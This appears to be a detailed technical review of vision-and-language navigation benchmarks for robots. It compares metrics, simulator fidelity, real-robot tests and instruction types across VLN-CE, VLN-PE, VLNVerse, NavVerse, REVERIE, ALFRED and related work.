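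Hong and colleagues separated finding possible waypoints from choosing among them. Their predictor uses colour and depth images from all around the agent to mark likely waypoints on a local map, without using the instruction. An agent designed for the graph then chooses among these points as if they were neighbouring camera positions. They trained the predictor to reproduce the original Matterport graph, which they had moved onto the floor of the continuous space. This partly restores the help that VLN-CE had removed, though the agent has to infer the connections from what it sees. For one of their two agents, the predictor cut the SPL gap between the graph and the continuous space by 18 points.

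*Sim-2-Sim Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Krantz and Lee, 2022) also moved a graph agent into VLN-CE. The agent lost some of its original performance but still beat the previous best success rate by 12 points. In *ETPNav* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the agent builds its own graph as it walks, linking predicted waypoints into a map. It plans a route over the map and passes each leg to a controller that avoids obstacles. This agent can recover from a wrong turn more easily, because places it passed earlier stay available as destinations.

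### Velocities

The Robo-VLN agent outputs a forward speed, a rate of turn and a stop signal. To create training examples, Irshad and colleagues used a planner to find a path along each route, then passed the path's points to a feedback controller, which keeps adjusting speed and turning to close the remaining distance. They recorded the controller's commands as the examples.

An episode succeeds if the robot stops within 3 m of the goal, either by giving the stop signal or by letting its turning speed fall below a threshold. A robot driving straight ahead would also meet the second condition as stated, so the actual test presumably checks forward speed too.

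Three agents that went directly from images and words to speeds succeeded in 28% to 33% of episodes in unseen buildings. Irshad and colleagues' own agent, which has two parts, reached 46%. The upper part reads the instruction and picks one of the four VLN-CE actions, and the lower part turns that choice into speeds by imitating the controller. The upper part also had extra training labels, so they gave the same labels to an agent without the division, and it reached 40%. The labels can therefore explain about seven of the 13 points gained over the best of the three direct agents, and the division about six. The results table doesn't report the spread across training runs, so the six-point difference is somewhat uncertain.

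The best Robo-VLN agent therefore still follows language by choosing among fixed steps, but unlike a VLN-CE agent, it must also learn to control its velocity. Its 46% success rate can't be fairly compared with the 32% in the VLN-CE paper, because Robo-VLN has no stairs and the agents differ. Its nDTW is lower, at 0.35 against 0.51, though Robo-VLN's much denser paths may explain part of the gap.

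### Scores on the graph and off it

On the graph, the first agent succeeded in 20.4% of test episodes. By 2020 the best agent in Krantz and colleagues' comparison reached 51%, and Wang and colleagues put the best methods of 2026 above 85%. They mention both the graph and continuous versions of the benchmark, but the figure seems to fit only the graph. Two papers from November 2026 compare dozens of agents in the continuous version, and none reaches 85%.

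One of the two, by Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNav*, lists Efficient-VLN as the best trained agent, with 73.2%. It is a model with eight billion parameters that works from colour images alone. The other, by Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Navigent*, reports the highest score in either paper, 84.0%. Success rates in unseen validation buildings developed as follows:

| Year | Agent in the continuous version | Success rate |
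|---|---|---|
| 2020 | first VLN-CE agent | 32% |
| 2021 | waypoint network, best version | 36% |
| 2022 | graph agent with waypoint predictor | 44% |
| 2023 | ETPNav | 57% |
| 2026 | Efficient-VLN | 73.2% |
| 2026 | Navigent | 84.0% |

Navigent uses GPT-6, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without further training the model. GPT-6 receives labelled images from several directions and up to eight earlier views, and outputs a short sequence of forward moves and turns. A separate program carries out part of the sequence in fixed steps and compares the distance covered with the distance commanded. It also tracks doorways and landmarks that GPT-6 has picked out, and interrupts the movement if the agent seems to have passed one. Zhou and colleagues then use GPT-6 to analyse failed training episodes and rewrite the instructions and the checking program.

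The simulator also tells Navigent its exact position and heading, which VLN-CE was meant to withhold. In a sample of 100 episodes, Navigent succeeded in 82, and in 76 when Zhou and colleagues removed the position and the record of visited places from GPT-6's input. The checking program still used the exact position, however. It is therefore unknown how well Navigent would do in VLN-CE without this help.

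The score is close to the 86.4% that people achieved on Room-to-Room, but those people clicked from one camera position to the next. Their result doesn't measure how well a person would do with 0.25 m steps and a 90-degree view.

### Why fixed steps do not test continuous control

A VLN-CE agent never sets a speed, so it cannot brake too late or take a corner too fast, and the robot in effect stands still between decisions. The steps are also exact. Wang and colleagues write the movement in continuous environments as

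sₜ₊₁ = Sim(sₜ, aₜ) + ε

where s is the agent's position and heading, a its action, and ε a random error. In the standard VLN-CE test ε is zero. If nothing blocks the way, a command to move 0.25 m moves the agent 0.25 m.

AlphaNav offers the most direct evidence that this takes little driving skill. Karim and colleagues trained a model to predict the direction of the route and when to stop, and wrote a fixed-rule controller to turn these predictions into VLN-CE steps. The controller succeeded in 99.7% of episodes when given the correct answers, but in 53.3% on average over three training runs when given the model's predictions. Nearly all of the failures must therefore come from the predictions, and many come from errors in predicting when to stop. One trained model's success rate rose from 53.6% to 72.5% when it was given the correct moment to stop.

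Krantz and colleagues noted that ordinary motion controllers can carry out the four actions, and that a nearby waypoint may well be the right output for a language-reading program to pass to a controller. If so, a benchmark can test the understanding of directions and leave driving to another test, provided the two kinds of failure are independent. Krantz and colleagues doubted that they are, because an agent has to learn which waypoints its controller cannot reach. The Robo-VLN results give some support to this doubt. One of the simple agents repeatedly drove into obstacles and used up its 1,000 steps, although the instructions came from the same source as in VLN-CE.

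Robo-VLN tests continuous control, but its simulated motion has no random error, and none of its five measures covers jerky driving. VLN-PE, a later version of the task, adds robot bodies under simulated physics.

### Which tests score the trajectory itself?

Many recent agents do more than choose a step from a fixed set. According to Zhou and colleagues, LightNav-0 generates trajectories suited to a particular robot, and DualVLN separates planning from generating continuous actions. Qwen-RobotNav predicts waypoints relative to the robot, including ones outside the camera's view.

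The scores take little account of what the agent controls. For the continuous version of Room-to-Room, both November 2026 papers compare agents on navigation error, success, oracle success and SPL. DualVLN's 64.3% success rate appears in the same columns as the results of agents that choose among four steps. None of these metrics measures which route the agent took. Zhou and colleagues also report nDTW, but only for RxR-CE, which is continuous too and has longer instructions. Several agents have no nDTW entry. Even nDTW does not show whether the predicted trajectory was smooth, or whether a controller had to correct it.

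*NaviTrace* (Windecker, Patel and colleagues, 2025) scores the path directly. A model receives one photograph of a real place, an instruction such as "Go to the red car", and the type of traveller: a person, a legged robot, a wheeled robot or a cyclist. It must return a path as a list of points in the image. The benchmark has 1,000 such scenarios, for which people drew more than 3,000 correct paths. Some scenarios have several correct paths because the traveller may pass an obstacle on either side.

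The error E of a predicted path T is the lowest value, over the correct paths T′, of

E = DTW(T, T′) + FDE(T, T′) + penalty(T)

DTW is the summed distance between paired points, as in nDTW, but measured in pixels. FDE is the distance between the two end points. The penalty rises when the path crosses ground that is unsuitable for this traveller, which a separate image-recognition program identifies. Windecker and colleagues then rescale the error so that a perfect path scores 100 and a vertical line up the middle of the picture scores 0:

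score = 100 · (3234.75 − E) / 3234.75

The formula does not divide DTW by the number of points, so a model that lists more points along the same line will get a larger error unless the points are first spaced evenly.

To test the score, Windecker and colleagues had people compare paths in pairs, then checked how well the resulting ranking agreed with the score's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement, and DTW alone gave 0.84. Some of the paths were deliberately wrong and so easy to rank last, so the agreement may be weaker among paths of similar quality.

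Human experts scored 75.40, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models from 2025, scored 34.38. When Gemini only had to name the end point and a straight line was drawn to it, the score was 29.65. A straight line to the correct end point scored 51.89. When Gemini was given the correct start and end and only had to draw the path between them, it scored 56.55. Its main difficulty was finding the destination, and its path drawing added less than five points to a straight line in both comparisons. The gap between AlphaNav's two stopping results is consistent with this, since that model also often failed to recognise where the route ended.

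Unlike VLN-CE, NaviTrace requires real-valued output and scores all of it, but no robot follows the path. The model receives one image, answers once and gets no feedback on where its first metre would have led. Pixels are also a poor unit for driving, because a ten-pixel error may be a few centimetres on the ground near the bottom of the image but several metres near the horizon. The score also cannot account for a particular robot's width, so a path through a gap too narrow for the robot can still score well.

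## How far do scores fall under simulated physics and on real robots?

NaviTrace and VLN-CE are realistic in different ways. NaviTrace uses real photographs, but nothing moves through them. VLN-CE lets an agent move and bump into furniture, but its images come from a scan with holes in it. Visual fidelity is how closely the agent's images match what a camera would record in the same place. Physical fidelity is how closely the robot's body behaves like a real one, including its weight, its momentum, and how its wheels slip or its legs trip.

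Three recent benchmarks aim for both. They run in Isaac Sim, a robot simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced VLN-PE in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*. In December of the same year came *VLNVerse*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), and in July 2026 *NavVerse*, by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026). The environments in use now differ as follows:

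| Environment | Example | Images | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Room-to-Room | real, but only from the spots where the camera stood | none |
| Scanned meshes, simple physics | VLN-CE | rendered from a scan, with holes and other artefacts | a cylinder that obstacles can block |
| Scanned meshes, full physics | VLN-PE | the same scans with adjustable lighting | legged and wheeled robots that can fall or get stuck |
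| Gaussian splats | one laboratory in VLN-PE | close to photographs, with some blur on floors and far away | the same robots |
| Synthetic scenes | VLNVerse | designed rooms with realistic shadows and reflections | a body with a set size and momentum, among objects with mass and friction |
| Real rooms | the robot study in the 2026 survey | real, with motion blur and lens flare | a real robot |

A Gaussian-splat scene is made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which a program fits to photographs so it can draw the place from any angle. The blobs have no solid surface, so the physics engine needs a separate model of the floor and walls.

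The 2026 survey rates the Room-to-Room simulator as highly photorealistic, while Lin and colleagues rate its rendering "low". The survey's rating seems fairer, because the agent sees photographs.

### VLN-PE: the same buildings with a robot in them

VLN-PE has two humanoid robots (the Unitree H1 and G1), a four-legged one (the Unitree Aliengo) and a small wheeled one (the Jetbot). The agent that reads the instruction outputs a step or a short displacement, and a separate walking controller, which learned by trial and error in simulation, turns that into leg movements.

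Wang, Xia and colleagues converted the 90 Room-to-Room buildings for the new simulator. The scanned floors had gaps that could catch a robot's leg, so volunteers helped repair them by hand. The platform also has ten synthetic homes and the Gaussian-splat laboratory.

The walking controller could not reliably manage stairs, so the researchers removed every episode that includes them, as Irshad and colleagues had done for Robo-VLN. This left 8,679 training episodes, about 80% of the 10,819 in VLN-CE, and 1,347 for validation in unseen buildings.

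One new score, the fall rate, is the share of episodes in which the robot tilts more than 15 degrees sideways or 35 degrees forwards or backwards, or its centre of mass sinks too close to its feet. The other, the stuck rate, is the share in which it moves less than 0.2 m and turns less than 15 degrees over 50 steps.

These results are for the H1 humanoid in unseen buildings. CMA is the attention-based agent from the VLN-CE paper. NaVid is a video-and-language model with seven billion parameters, and RDP is a new agent that predicts a series of real-valued displacements and turns.

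| Agent | Trained in | Success | Falls | Stuck | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | VLN-CE | 16.0% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 6.6 m |
| NaVid | VLN-CE | 22.4% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 7.1 m |
| CMA | VLN-PE | 18.8% | 18.6% | 3.1% | 10.1 m |
| RDP | VLN-PE | 22.0% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 11.8 m |
| CMA | VLN-CE, then VLN-PE | 23.3% | 18.6% | 4.8% | 8.6 m |

Wang, Xia and colleagues report that agents moved over from VLN-CE lose 34% of their success rate on average, but they don't explain how they calculated this. For three of the agents, they report declines of 10%, 16% and 18%. These must be percentage points, since adding 16 to CMA's success rate of 16.0% after the move gives the 32% that Krantz and colleagues measured in VLN-CE. On that reading, the three agents lost between 40% and 50% of their success rate, which is more than the reported average.

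The fall rate is hard to interpret without the distance walked, because an agent that gives up early has less chance to fall. CMA fell in more episodes after training in VLN-PE (18.6%) than before (15.1%), but it also walked about 50% farther, so its falls per 100 m dropped from about 2.3 to 1.8. NaVid fell least both per episode and per 100 m (about 1.2 times). The researchers credit the general knowledge in its large model, but NaVid also differs from the other agents in its input and in how it chooses step length, so the cause is uncertain.

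### How much of the loss is physical?

VLN-PE has a setting called flash control, which moves the robot instantly to each commanded position instead of making it walk. The CMA agent from VLN-CE succeeded in 32% of episodes in the old simulator, compared with 21.7% in the new one with flash control and 16% with walking. Roughly ten points of the sixteen-point drop therefore occurred without walking. This split is approximate because the 32% includes episodes with stairs.

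The main change over the first ten points of the drop was in what the agent saw. The new simulator renders and lights the rooms differently, and the humanoid's camera is higher than the 1.2 m the agent was used to. Training a basic version of CMA with its camera at 1.8 m raised its success rate on the humanoid from 10.3% to 13.6%.

In another experiment they trained CMA from scratch and varied only whether the walking controller was active:

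| Walking in training | Walking in the test | Success, unseen buildings | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 21.3% | 0% |
| no | yes | 13.5% | 25.7% |
| yes | yes | 18.8% | 18.6% |

An agent that had not trained on images from a walking robot lost 7.8 points when it had to walk. An agent that had trained on such images, which sway as the robot moves, lost only 2.5. With 1,347 test episodes, the 2.5-point loss could be chance, and in buildings from the training set this agent came out slightly ahead (21.1% against 20.2%). Most of the loss from walking in this experiment came from the mismatch between training and test.

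The mismatch is much bigger for the four-legged robot, whose camera sits about 0.5 m above the floor. The CMA agent from VLN-CE succeeded in only 4.7% of episodes on this robot, and in 17.0% after training on data from it. Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute the differences between robots mainly to camera height, but the wheeled Jetbot doesn't fit this explanation as well. They had raised its simulated camera to about 1.2 m, yet the same agent succeeded in only 11.0% of episodes, and in only 12.0% after training on the Jetbot's own data.

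The best results came from training a single agent on VLN-CE data combined with data from all three types of robot. It reached 26.9% on the humanoid, 23.8% on the four-legged robot and 20.0% on the Jetbot. Part of the gain may come simply from having more training examples.

### Light and rendering

Dimming the simulated lamps from a daytime to a night-time setting cut NaVid's success rate from 22.4% to 10.0%. With only a light on the robot itself, the rate was 11.2%. CMA's rate dropped by less than two points in either condition, and RDP's did not drop. The researchers attribute this to CMA and RDP having a depth sensor, which doesn't need light, while NaVid relies on colour images. But CMA and RDP had also trained in VLN-PE and NaVid had not, which could also explain the difference. Separating the two explanations would require testing a version of NaVid trained in VLN-PE, or a CMA without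 depth.

In the Gaussian-splat laboratory, NaVid succeeded in 5.8% of episodes. It turned in circles and covered 1.4 m on average. RDP succeeded in 26.8% without any training in that laboratory. Wang, Xia and colleagues suspect that NaVid reacts to small rendering errors that people don't notice. If so, people's ratings of photorealism are not much use for predicting how an agent will do.

CMA was also tested on a real robot, the four-legged Unitree Go2, in 14 indoor episodes. It succeeded once with its VLN-CE training alone and four times after further training in VLN-PE. The gain of three successes in 14 episodes is encouraging but could easily be luck.

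### One hundred instructions in ten real places

The July 2026 survey by Wang, Sheng and colleagues contains a larger test on a real robot. (The survey's first author, Liuyi Wang, is also the first author of the VLN-PE paper.) The robot has two driven wheels, a camera on a pole at a height of 1.5 m and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding surfaces. A small onboard computer controls the motors, and the navigation model runs on a remote server over Wi-Fi.

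The ten places include laboratories, lounges, libraries, cafés, homes and an outdoor garden. The researchers wrote ten instructions for each. Seven were step-by-step directions in the style of Room-to-Room, two expressed an intention ("I'm feeling tired"), and one required the robot to turn round and go back. They ran each of two systems once on every instruction, for 200 runs in all.

JanusVLN, the "monolithic" system, converts images from a single colour camera directly into the same fixed steps as in VLN-CE. CLASH, the "hierarchical" system, picks a waypoint from a full panorama. Conventional robot software then uses the LiDAR to build a map, track the robot's position and drive it to the waypoint.

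| | JanusVLN | CLASH |
|---|---|---|
| Success in VLN-CE | 61% | 66% |
| Success on the real robot | 22% | 51% |
| Came within range of the goal at any time | 27% | 67% |
| Strict success | 17% | 37% |
| Runs with a collision | 51% | 7% |

Strict success also requires the robot to stop in a place that matches the instruction. If the instruction is to stop once out of the door, a robot that stops just inside it passes the 3 m rule but fails the strict one. CLASH lost 14 points this way, even though its waypoints were usually safe to reach.

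With 100 runs each, chance alone would not produce a gap of 29 points. The study is good evidence that CLASH as a whole works better than JanusVLN on this robot, and that a 5-point lead in simulation is a poor guide to the lead in real rooms. It cannot show that a hierarchical design is better, because CLASH had a wider view, a laser scanner, a map and a memory of places it had passed, and JanusVLN had none of these. Wang, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this. To test the design, they would have to give both systems the same sensors and obstacle avoidance.

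The collision rule greatly affects these scores. The researchers ended a run as soon as the robot hit something, whereas the usual VLN-CE setting lets the agent slide along the obstacle. If every run with a collision counted as a failure, JanusVLN succeeded in 22 of its 49 collision-free runs (45%) and CLASH in 51 of 93 (55%), so most of the gap between them disappears. The comparison is rough, because JanusVLN may have had its collisions on the harder routes, but it suggests that JanusVLN's main problem was hitting things rather than misreading directions. CLASH's few collisions happened in two places with low steps, which were below the laser's scanning plane.

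The rooms, camera, collision rule and instructions all differ from VLN-CE, so JanusVLN's drop from 61% to 22% also has several possible causes. The effect of the instructions can be worked out from the results for each type. CLASH succeeded on 7 of the 20 intention instructions and none of the 10 that involved going back. Its other 44 successes were on the 70 step-by-step instructions, a rate of 63%, which is close to its 66% in simulation. JanusVLN succeeded on 5 intention instructions, 2 that involved going back and 15 step-by-step ones, so its step-by-step rate was just 21%. The harder instructions therefore explain most of CLASH's decline but none of JanusVLN's.

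Homes did not turn out to be clearly easier than the other places, although nearly all the training buildings are homes.

### VLNVerse: new rooms and five tasks

Most later benchmarks reuse the Room-to-Room buildings, so agents may just be getting better at navigating those houses. Lin and colleagues built 263 new home environments by hand, 177 for training, 33 for unseen validation and 53 for the final test. The survey mistakenly lists them as Gaussian splats. The same scenes serve five tasks: following step-by-step directions, finding a goal from a description, finding a goal from a description and a photograph, finding two or three goals in a row, and finding a described goal while a language model answers the agent's questions.

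VLNVerse has something that VLN-CE lacked, a score for people who moved freely through the simulated rooms. Volunteers with no background in the field steered with a keyboard and succeeded in 86.0% of the step-by-step episodes and 77.2% of those with a described goal. The programs did much worse:

| Agent | Step-by-step directions | Described goal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0% | 77.2% |
| NFM, not trained on VLNVerse | 51.6% | 38.0% |
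| Uni-NaVid, not trained on VLNVerse | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| GAMA, the researchers' own agent | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| RDP | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| CMA | 28.8% | 31.9% |

NFM and Uni-NaVid, large models trained on millions of examples from other sources, beat the smaller agents trained on VLNVerse itself when the directions were detailed. Uni-NaVid lost its advantage when the instruction only described the goal.

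On the task with several goals, an agent built on a general language model reached the first goal in 77.1% of episodes, the second in 46.3% and the third in 10.6%. The agent did not have to deal with obstacles in this test, so the decline comes from the agent losing track of the task.

VLNVerse doesn't measure falls. Its agent is an upright body with a set height and width that objects can push aside but not knock over. Although VLNVerse uses a full physics engine, its agent is closer to VLN-CE's cylinder than to a walking humanoid.

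### NavVerse: from a room to the street

Wu and colleagues' NavVerse has 100 indoor scenes, 50 outdoor city scenes and 50 that place an indoor layout behind a street front, so the robot can leave through the door and continue outside. The outdoor scenes have kerbs, and surfaces such as roads and grass differ in friction. The main tests use Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

An agent in NavVerse can send fixed steps, a list of waypoints, or forward, sideways and turning speeds. The speeds allow continuous control, but none of the four baseline agents uses them. Three use fixed steps and one uses waypoints.

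Of the 10,000 episodes, 3,000 have route instructions, and 450 of those are for testing. In the other 7,000, the robot must find an object or a type of place, such as a restaurant. Wu and colleagues tested only Uni-NaVid on route instructions, because none of their other agents accepts them. It succeeded in 10.7% of episodes indoors, 14.0% outdoors and 7.3% when the route led from inside to outside. In 37% of these mixed episodes, the robot never left the building. Falls ended 32 of the 150 indoor episodes (about 21%) but only 7 of the 150 outdoors, where the robot has more room and less to trip over.

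Uni-NaVid scores 10.7% in NavVerse and 45.7% in VLNVerse, but the tests differ too much to compare these results. NavVerse requires the robot to end within 1.6 m of the goal, about half the usual distance. The benchmarks also define safety scores differently. "Collision rate" is the share of episodes with a collision in NavVerse, but the number of collisions per action in VLNVerse. NavVerse counts a fall only when the robot tilts more than 45 degrees, so a 20-degree sideways tilt is a fall in VLN-PE but not in NavVerse.

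NavVerse offers a way to test finding a route separately from walking it. Wu and colleagues tested SGImagineNav, a map-based agent, on finding an object with increasing amounts of help. It succeeded in 6.4% of episodes on its own, 27.8% when given the goal's position and 100% when given the complete route. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had already discarded every episode that a simulated robot could not complete in a trial run, but it does show that the low scores in NavVerse are not due to impossible routes.

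The TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, completed 47.5% of the same routes on a high-friction surface and 30.8% on a more slippery one. It was given the correct route both times. Spot completed all of the routes on both surfaces.

### Does a simpler simulator isolate language understanding?

There are reasonable arguments for not simulating the robot's body. When a robot trips over a rug, researchers can't tell whether it understood "turn left after the sofa". Simple simulators also need less computing, whereas testing one small agent in VLN-PE takes about four hours on eight graphics processors. Other researchers are improving walking separately, so a score that depends on today's walking controller will soon be out of date.

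Lin and colleagues used this reasoning in their own experiments. They ran agents based on a general language model in two ways. In "strict" runs, an episode failed as soon as an obstacle pushed the agent 0.1 m off course. In "Tel-Hop" runs, the agent jumped from one waypoint to the next and ignored whatever stood between them. One agent's success rate was 25.5% with jumps and 16.7% under the strict rule. The share of episodes in which the agents came near the goal at any point changed even more:

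| Agent | With jumps | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a written history | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Keeps a map | 55.3% | 23.4% |
| Written history, reasons step by step first | 50.5% | 18.8% |
| Map, reasons step by step first | 72.4% | 22.4% |

Reasoning before acting added 17 points to the map agent's score when it could jump between positions, but nothing when it had to travel between them, probably because collisions ended the episodes before the reasoning could help. The strict results alone would make the reasoning look useless, which is the best evidence for keeping the simpler test. But a researcher who relied only on the simpler test would have expected an improvement on a robot, and there was none.

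Krantz and colleagues doubted that following directions and driving can be tested separately, and the newer results are mixed. In VLN-PE, walking lowered scores only slightly once the agent had trained with it. CLASH, which uses conventional software for the driving, did about as well on step-by-step directions in real rooms as in simulation. But CLASH also sent its robot towards steps that the laser could not detect, and the TurtleBot fails more than half the time on routes that suit Spot.

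Simple simulators are therefore a fair way to compare how well agents follow directions, as long as the scores aren't taken as predictions of how a robot would perform. Running both versions, as Lin and colleagues did, is better, because the difference shows how much the score falls when an agent has to control a body. But they ran their dialogue task only with jumps, so the agent never had to move around obstacles such as tables. In that task, the map agent succeeded in 67.0% of episodes when it could ask a language model questions, compared with 42.2% when it could not.

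## How much does the instruction tell the agent?

Questions helped the agent in that last test partly because its instruction described only the goal. Comparisons of benchmarks list this kind of difference under "instruction type", but the label covers two separate things.

Instructions differ in how detailed they are and in what they ask the agent to do. *REVERIE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares datasets by "guidance level", which is "detailed" for Room-to-Room and "high" for tasks that only name a goal. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) calls this property "granularity". An instruction may ask the agent to move, handle objects, change how it acts or change its plan, which Ma and colleagues record in columns for navigation, manipulation, adaptation and replanning. Detail and the kind of action requested can vary separately. "Wash the mug" is short but asks the agent to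 handle an object, while a long list of turns asks only for movement.

### One trip, four instructions

Suppose a robot stands in the front hall of a house it has never seen, and a person wants it to go to a green armchair in the study. The table shows four things the person might say.

| Instruction | What the agent has to supply |
|---|---|
| "Go past the stairs, turn left at the piano, take the second door and stop by the green armchair" | which shapes in its images are the stairs, the piano and the door; how much of the route it has covered; when to stop |
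| "Go to the green armchair in the study" | where a study is likely to be, which rooms to try first, and whether an armchair it sees is the right one |
| "Put a clean mug on the table by the green armchair" | all of the above, plus where mugs are kept, that a dirty one needs a sink, the order of the steps, and which steps it has already done |
| "Find the chair" | where chairs are likely to be, and which one the person means |

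For the first three instructions, the agent can find everything it needs by looking around and using general knowledge about houses. But if the house has eight chairs, looking around won't show which one the person meant in the last instruction.

An instruction's length is a poor guide to how much it helps the agent. Room-to-Room's directions average 29 words. Instructions in the SOON dataset average 47, according to *ViSMoE* (2026), which presents a navigation agent. But SOON's extra words describe the target and its surroundings, so the agent still has to find its own route.

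### A remote object: REVERIE

REVERIE uses the second kind of instruction in the same 90 photographed buildings as Room-to-Room, and the agent again jumps between camera positions. Its 21,702 instructions average 18 words and cover 4,140 target objects. The target is always in another room, out of sight at the start. Once the agent has found the target, it marks it with a box in the image or picks it from a list of candidates, and it may answer only once. About seven objects are in range at the typical goal position.

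Many of REVERIE's instructions describe household chores, but the benchmark only tests whether the agent can find the right object. Given "Fold the towel in the bathroom with the fishing theme", for example, the agent has to point out the towel but not fold it.

People picked out the right object in 77.84% of the test episodes. They stopped within 3 m of it in 81.51%, not far below the 86.4% that people reached with Room-to-Room's full directions. The lack of a route lengthened their paths more than it lowered their success rate. They walked 21.2 m on average, while the shortest paths averaged 9.4 m, and their SPL was only 53.66%. Because any detour lowers SPL, the metric penalizes even a sensible search when the instruction gives only the goal.

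The agents of 2019 did far worse, with the best identifying the right object in 11.28% of test episodes. *P3Nav* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.75%, with 60.06% of episodes ending within 3 m of the object. Its agent therefore identified the right object in about two thirds of those episodes, compared with about 95% for people. Shi and colleagues call the gap between arriving and identifying the "Last-3-Meter Grounding Gap", and propose scoring the distance to the object itself and whether the agent detects it in its final view.

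### A household task: ALFRED

ALFRED has the third kind of instruction. Each instruction states the goal in one sentence and lists the steps. The goal might be to rinse a mug and put it in the coffee maker, and one of the steps might be to walk to the coffee maker on the right. The dataset has 25,743 instructions for 8,055 demonstrations of chores in 120 simulated rooms. The chores are of seven types, and a demonstration takes about 50 actions. The agent has five movement actions, seven for handling objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice) and a stop action. To handle an object, it has to mark the object's pixels in its camera image.

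The test scores the state of the room, not where the agent stands. The task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions: a potato has been sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter, and the same slice is both hot and on a counter. An agent that slices a potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four, so it gets 50% on the partial score and zero on task success.

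Because every task comes with both a goal and steps, researchers can remove the steps and test the same agent on the same chores. Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ESCAPE*, collected results for six agents under both conditions, and *RePlan-Bot* (2026) adds a seventh. These are the success rates in unseen rooms:

| Agent | Goal and steps | Goal only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILM | 26.5% | 24.5% | 2.0 |
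| LGS-RPA | 35.4% | 27.8% | 7.6 |
| Prompter | 45.3% | 41.5% | 3.8 |
| CAPEAM | 46.1% | 43.7% | 2.4 |
| RePlan-Bot | 47.6% | 44.8% | 2.8 |
| DISCO | 56.5% | 54.7% | 1.8 |
| ESCAPE | 60.8% | 56.0% | 4.8 |

In the original ALFRED paper, no agent completed more than 0.5% of tasks in unseen rooms. People completed 91% of a sample of 100 tasks when given both the goal and the steps. FILM followed in 2022.

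In ALFRED, step-by-step instructions add surprisingly little, probably because the benchmark has only seven types of task. An agent that recognises "clean an object and put it somewhere" can fill in the sink, the tap and the order of events from training, or from a sequence its designers wrote by hand. Any slice on any counter also counts as correct, so the agent rarely needs the steps to find out which object the person meant.

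Zhai, Sha and Li (2026) give the planner in *AtomTree* only the goal, arguing that people rarely spell out every step when they ask for something. The planner is DeepSeek-V3, a general language model with no training on ALFRED's demonstrations. It either splits the current goal into smaller ones or carries out a single action, and after a failure it returns to the larger goal and plans again. It succeeded in 41.20% of unseen test episodes.

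Their experiments also show that an agent given only a goal does better with a record of what it has seen and tried. Without a memory, the planner succeeded in 24.7% of validation episodes in unseen rooms. A short text list of the objects seen and the actions tried raised this to 40.2%. Without the list, a planner that had already washed a lettuce could read "put the washed lettuce into the refrigerator" and set off to wash it again. In Zhai and colleagues' analysis of an earlier agent, FLARE, planning errors accounted for 38.9% of failures on tasks of up to seven planned steps and 68.7% on longer ones.

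### Several goals in a row: GOAT-Bench and LHPR-VLN

Some benchmarks combine several goals into one long episode. In GOAT-Bench, the agent goes to one target after another, each given as a category name, a description or a photograph. Wang and colleagues list it with 725,000 samples, the most of any indoor dataset in their table. LHPR-VLN, which is built around tasks with several stages, has about 3,000.

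An agent given several goals in sequence also needs memory. The armchair it passed while looking for the printer may be its next target, and if it remembers where the armchair was, it can go straight back. In VLNVerse's multi-goal task, the agent reached the third goal in 10.6% of episodes. If every goal had been as easy as the first, it would have reached the third in about 46%.

Sun, Yang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Isolation* that the stages in LHPR-VLN mostly repeat the same kind of task, so the agent never has to change its approach. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to test a general household robot. Repeated tasks are still useful for testing memory on its own, since a failure at the third goal can't come from a skill that the first two didn't need.

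### Mixed tasks: OmniNavBench

Each instruction in OmniNavBench (2026) combines two or more tasks, drawn from six kinds. In one example, the robot has to follow a man until he stops in a bedroom, go back to the kitchen while keeping clear of a woman by the table, find the microwave and say how many pots are next to it. The 1,779 instructions average 42 words, and 39% have two parts, 32% have three and 29% have four or more. The 170 scenes run in Isaac Sim with simulated physics, and the robot is wheeled, four-legged or humanoid.

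Sun and colleagues tested four existing agents without further training on the new tasks. The highest success rate was 8.74%, by OmniNav on the four-legged robot, and most were below 2%. Falls explain some of the failures, since the humanoid fell in 60–80% of episodes. But the wheeled robot rarely fell, and no agent succeeded in more than 1.96% of its episodes.

Even the 8.74% success rate overstates how many instructions the agent carried out. By the formula, an episode succeeds if the robot stops within 2 m of the final goal. On average, the same agent and robot strictly completed only 1.94% of an instruction's parts. If success required completing every part, that average would be at least 8.74%, so some runs counted as successful must have skipped parts of the instruction, perhaps by never following the man at all.

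With the four-legged robot, Uni-NaVid made on average 44.5% of the possible progress on the separate parts, yet it succeeded in 1.96% of episodes. It came close enough to the final goal in 26.5% of episodes but usually failed to stop there.

### Does success on one form predict success on another?

In ALFRED, the seven agents in the table rank in the same order with and without step-by-step instructions. But both columns use the same rooms and the same seven chores, so they differ only in how much detail the instructions give.

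An agent's score on one benchmark is a much weaker guide to its score on another. FAST, one of the best Room-to-Room agents of 2019, had an SPL of 43% in Room-to-Room's unseen validation buildings. A version of it scored 6.17% in REVERIE's, although both benchmarks use the same kind of photographs and the same way of moving. On REVERIE it walked almost 30 m per episode, about three times the shortest distance. FAST had relied on matching each phrase of the instruction to the next view, which was of little use on REVERIE because the instructions there don't describe a route.

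Newer agents show a gap too, though its size is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reports that its method succeeds 78% of the time on Room-to-Room and 37.65% on REVERIE. REVERIE success also requires picking the right object, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. VLNVerse allows a cleaner comparison because it scores both step-by-step directions and described goals by where the agent stops. Uni-NaVid beat RDP on the directions but lost to it on the described goals, so a researcher who chose an agent by the first score would have the weaker one for the second task.

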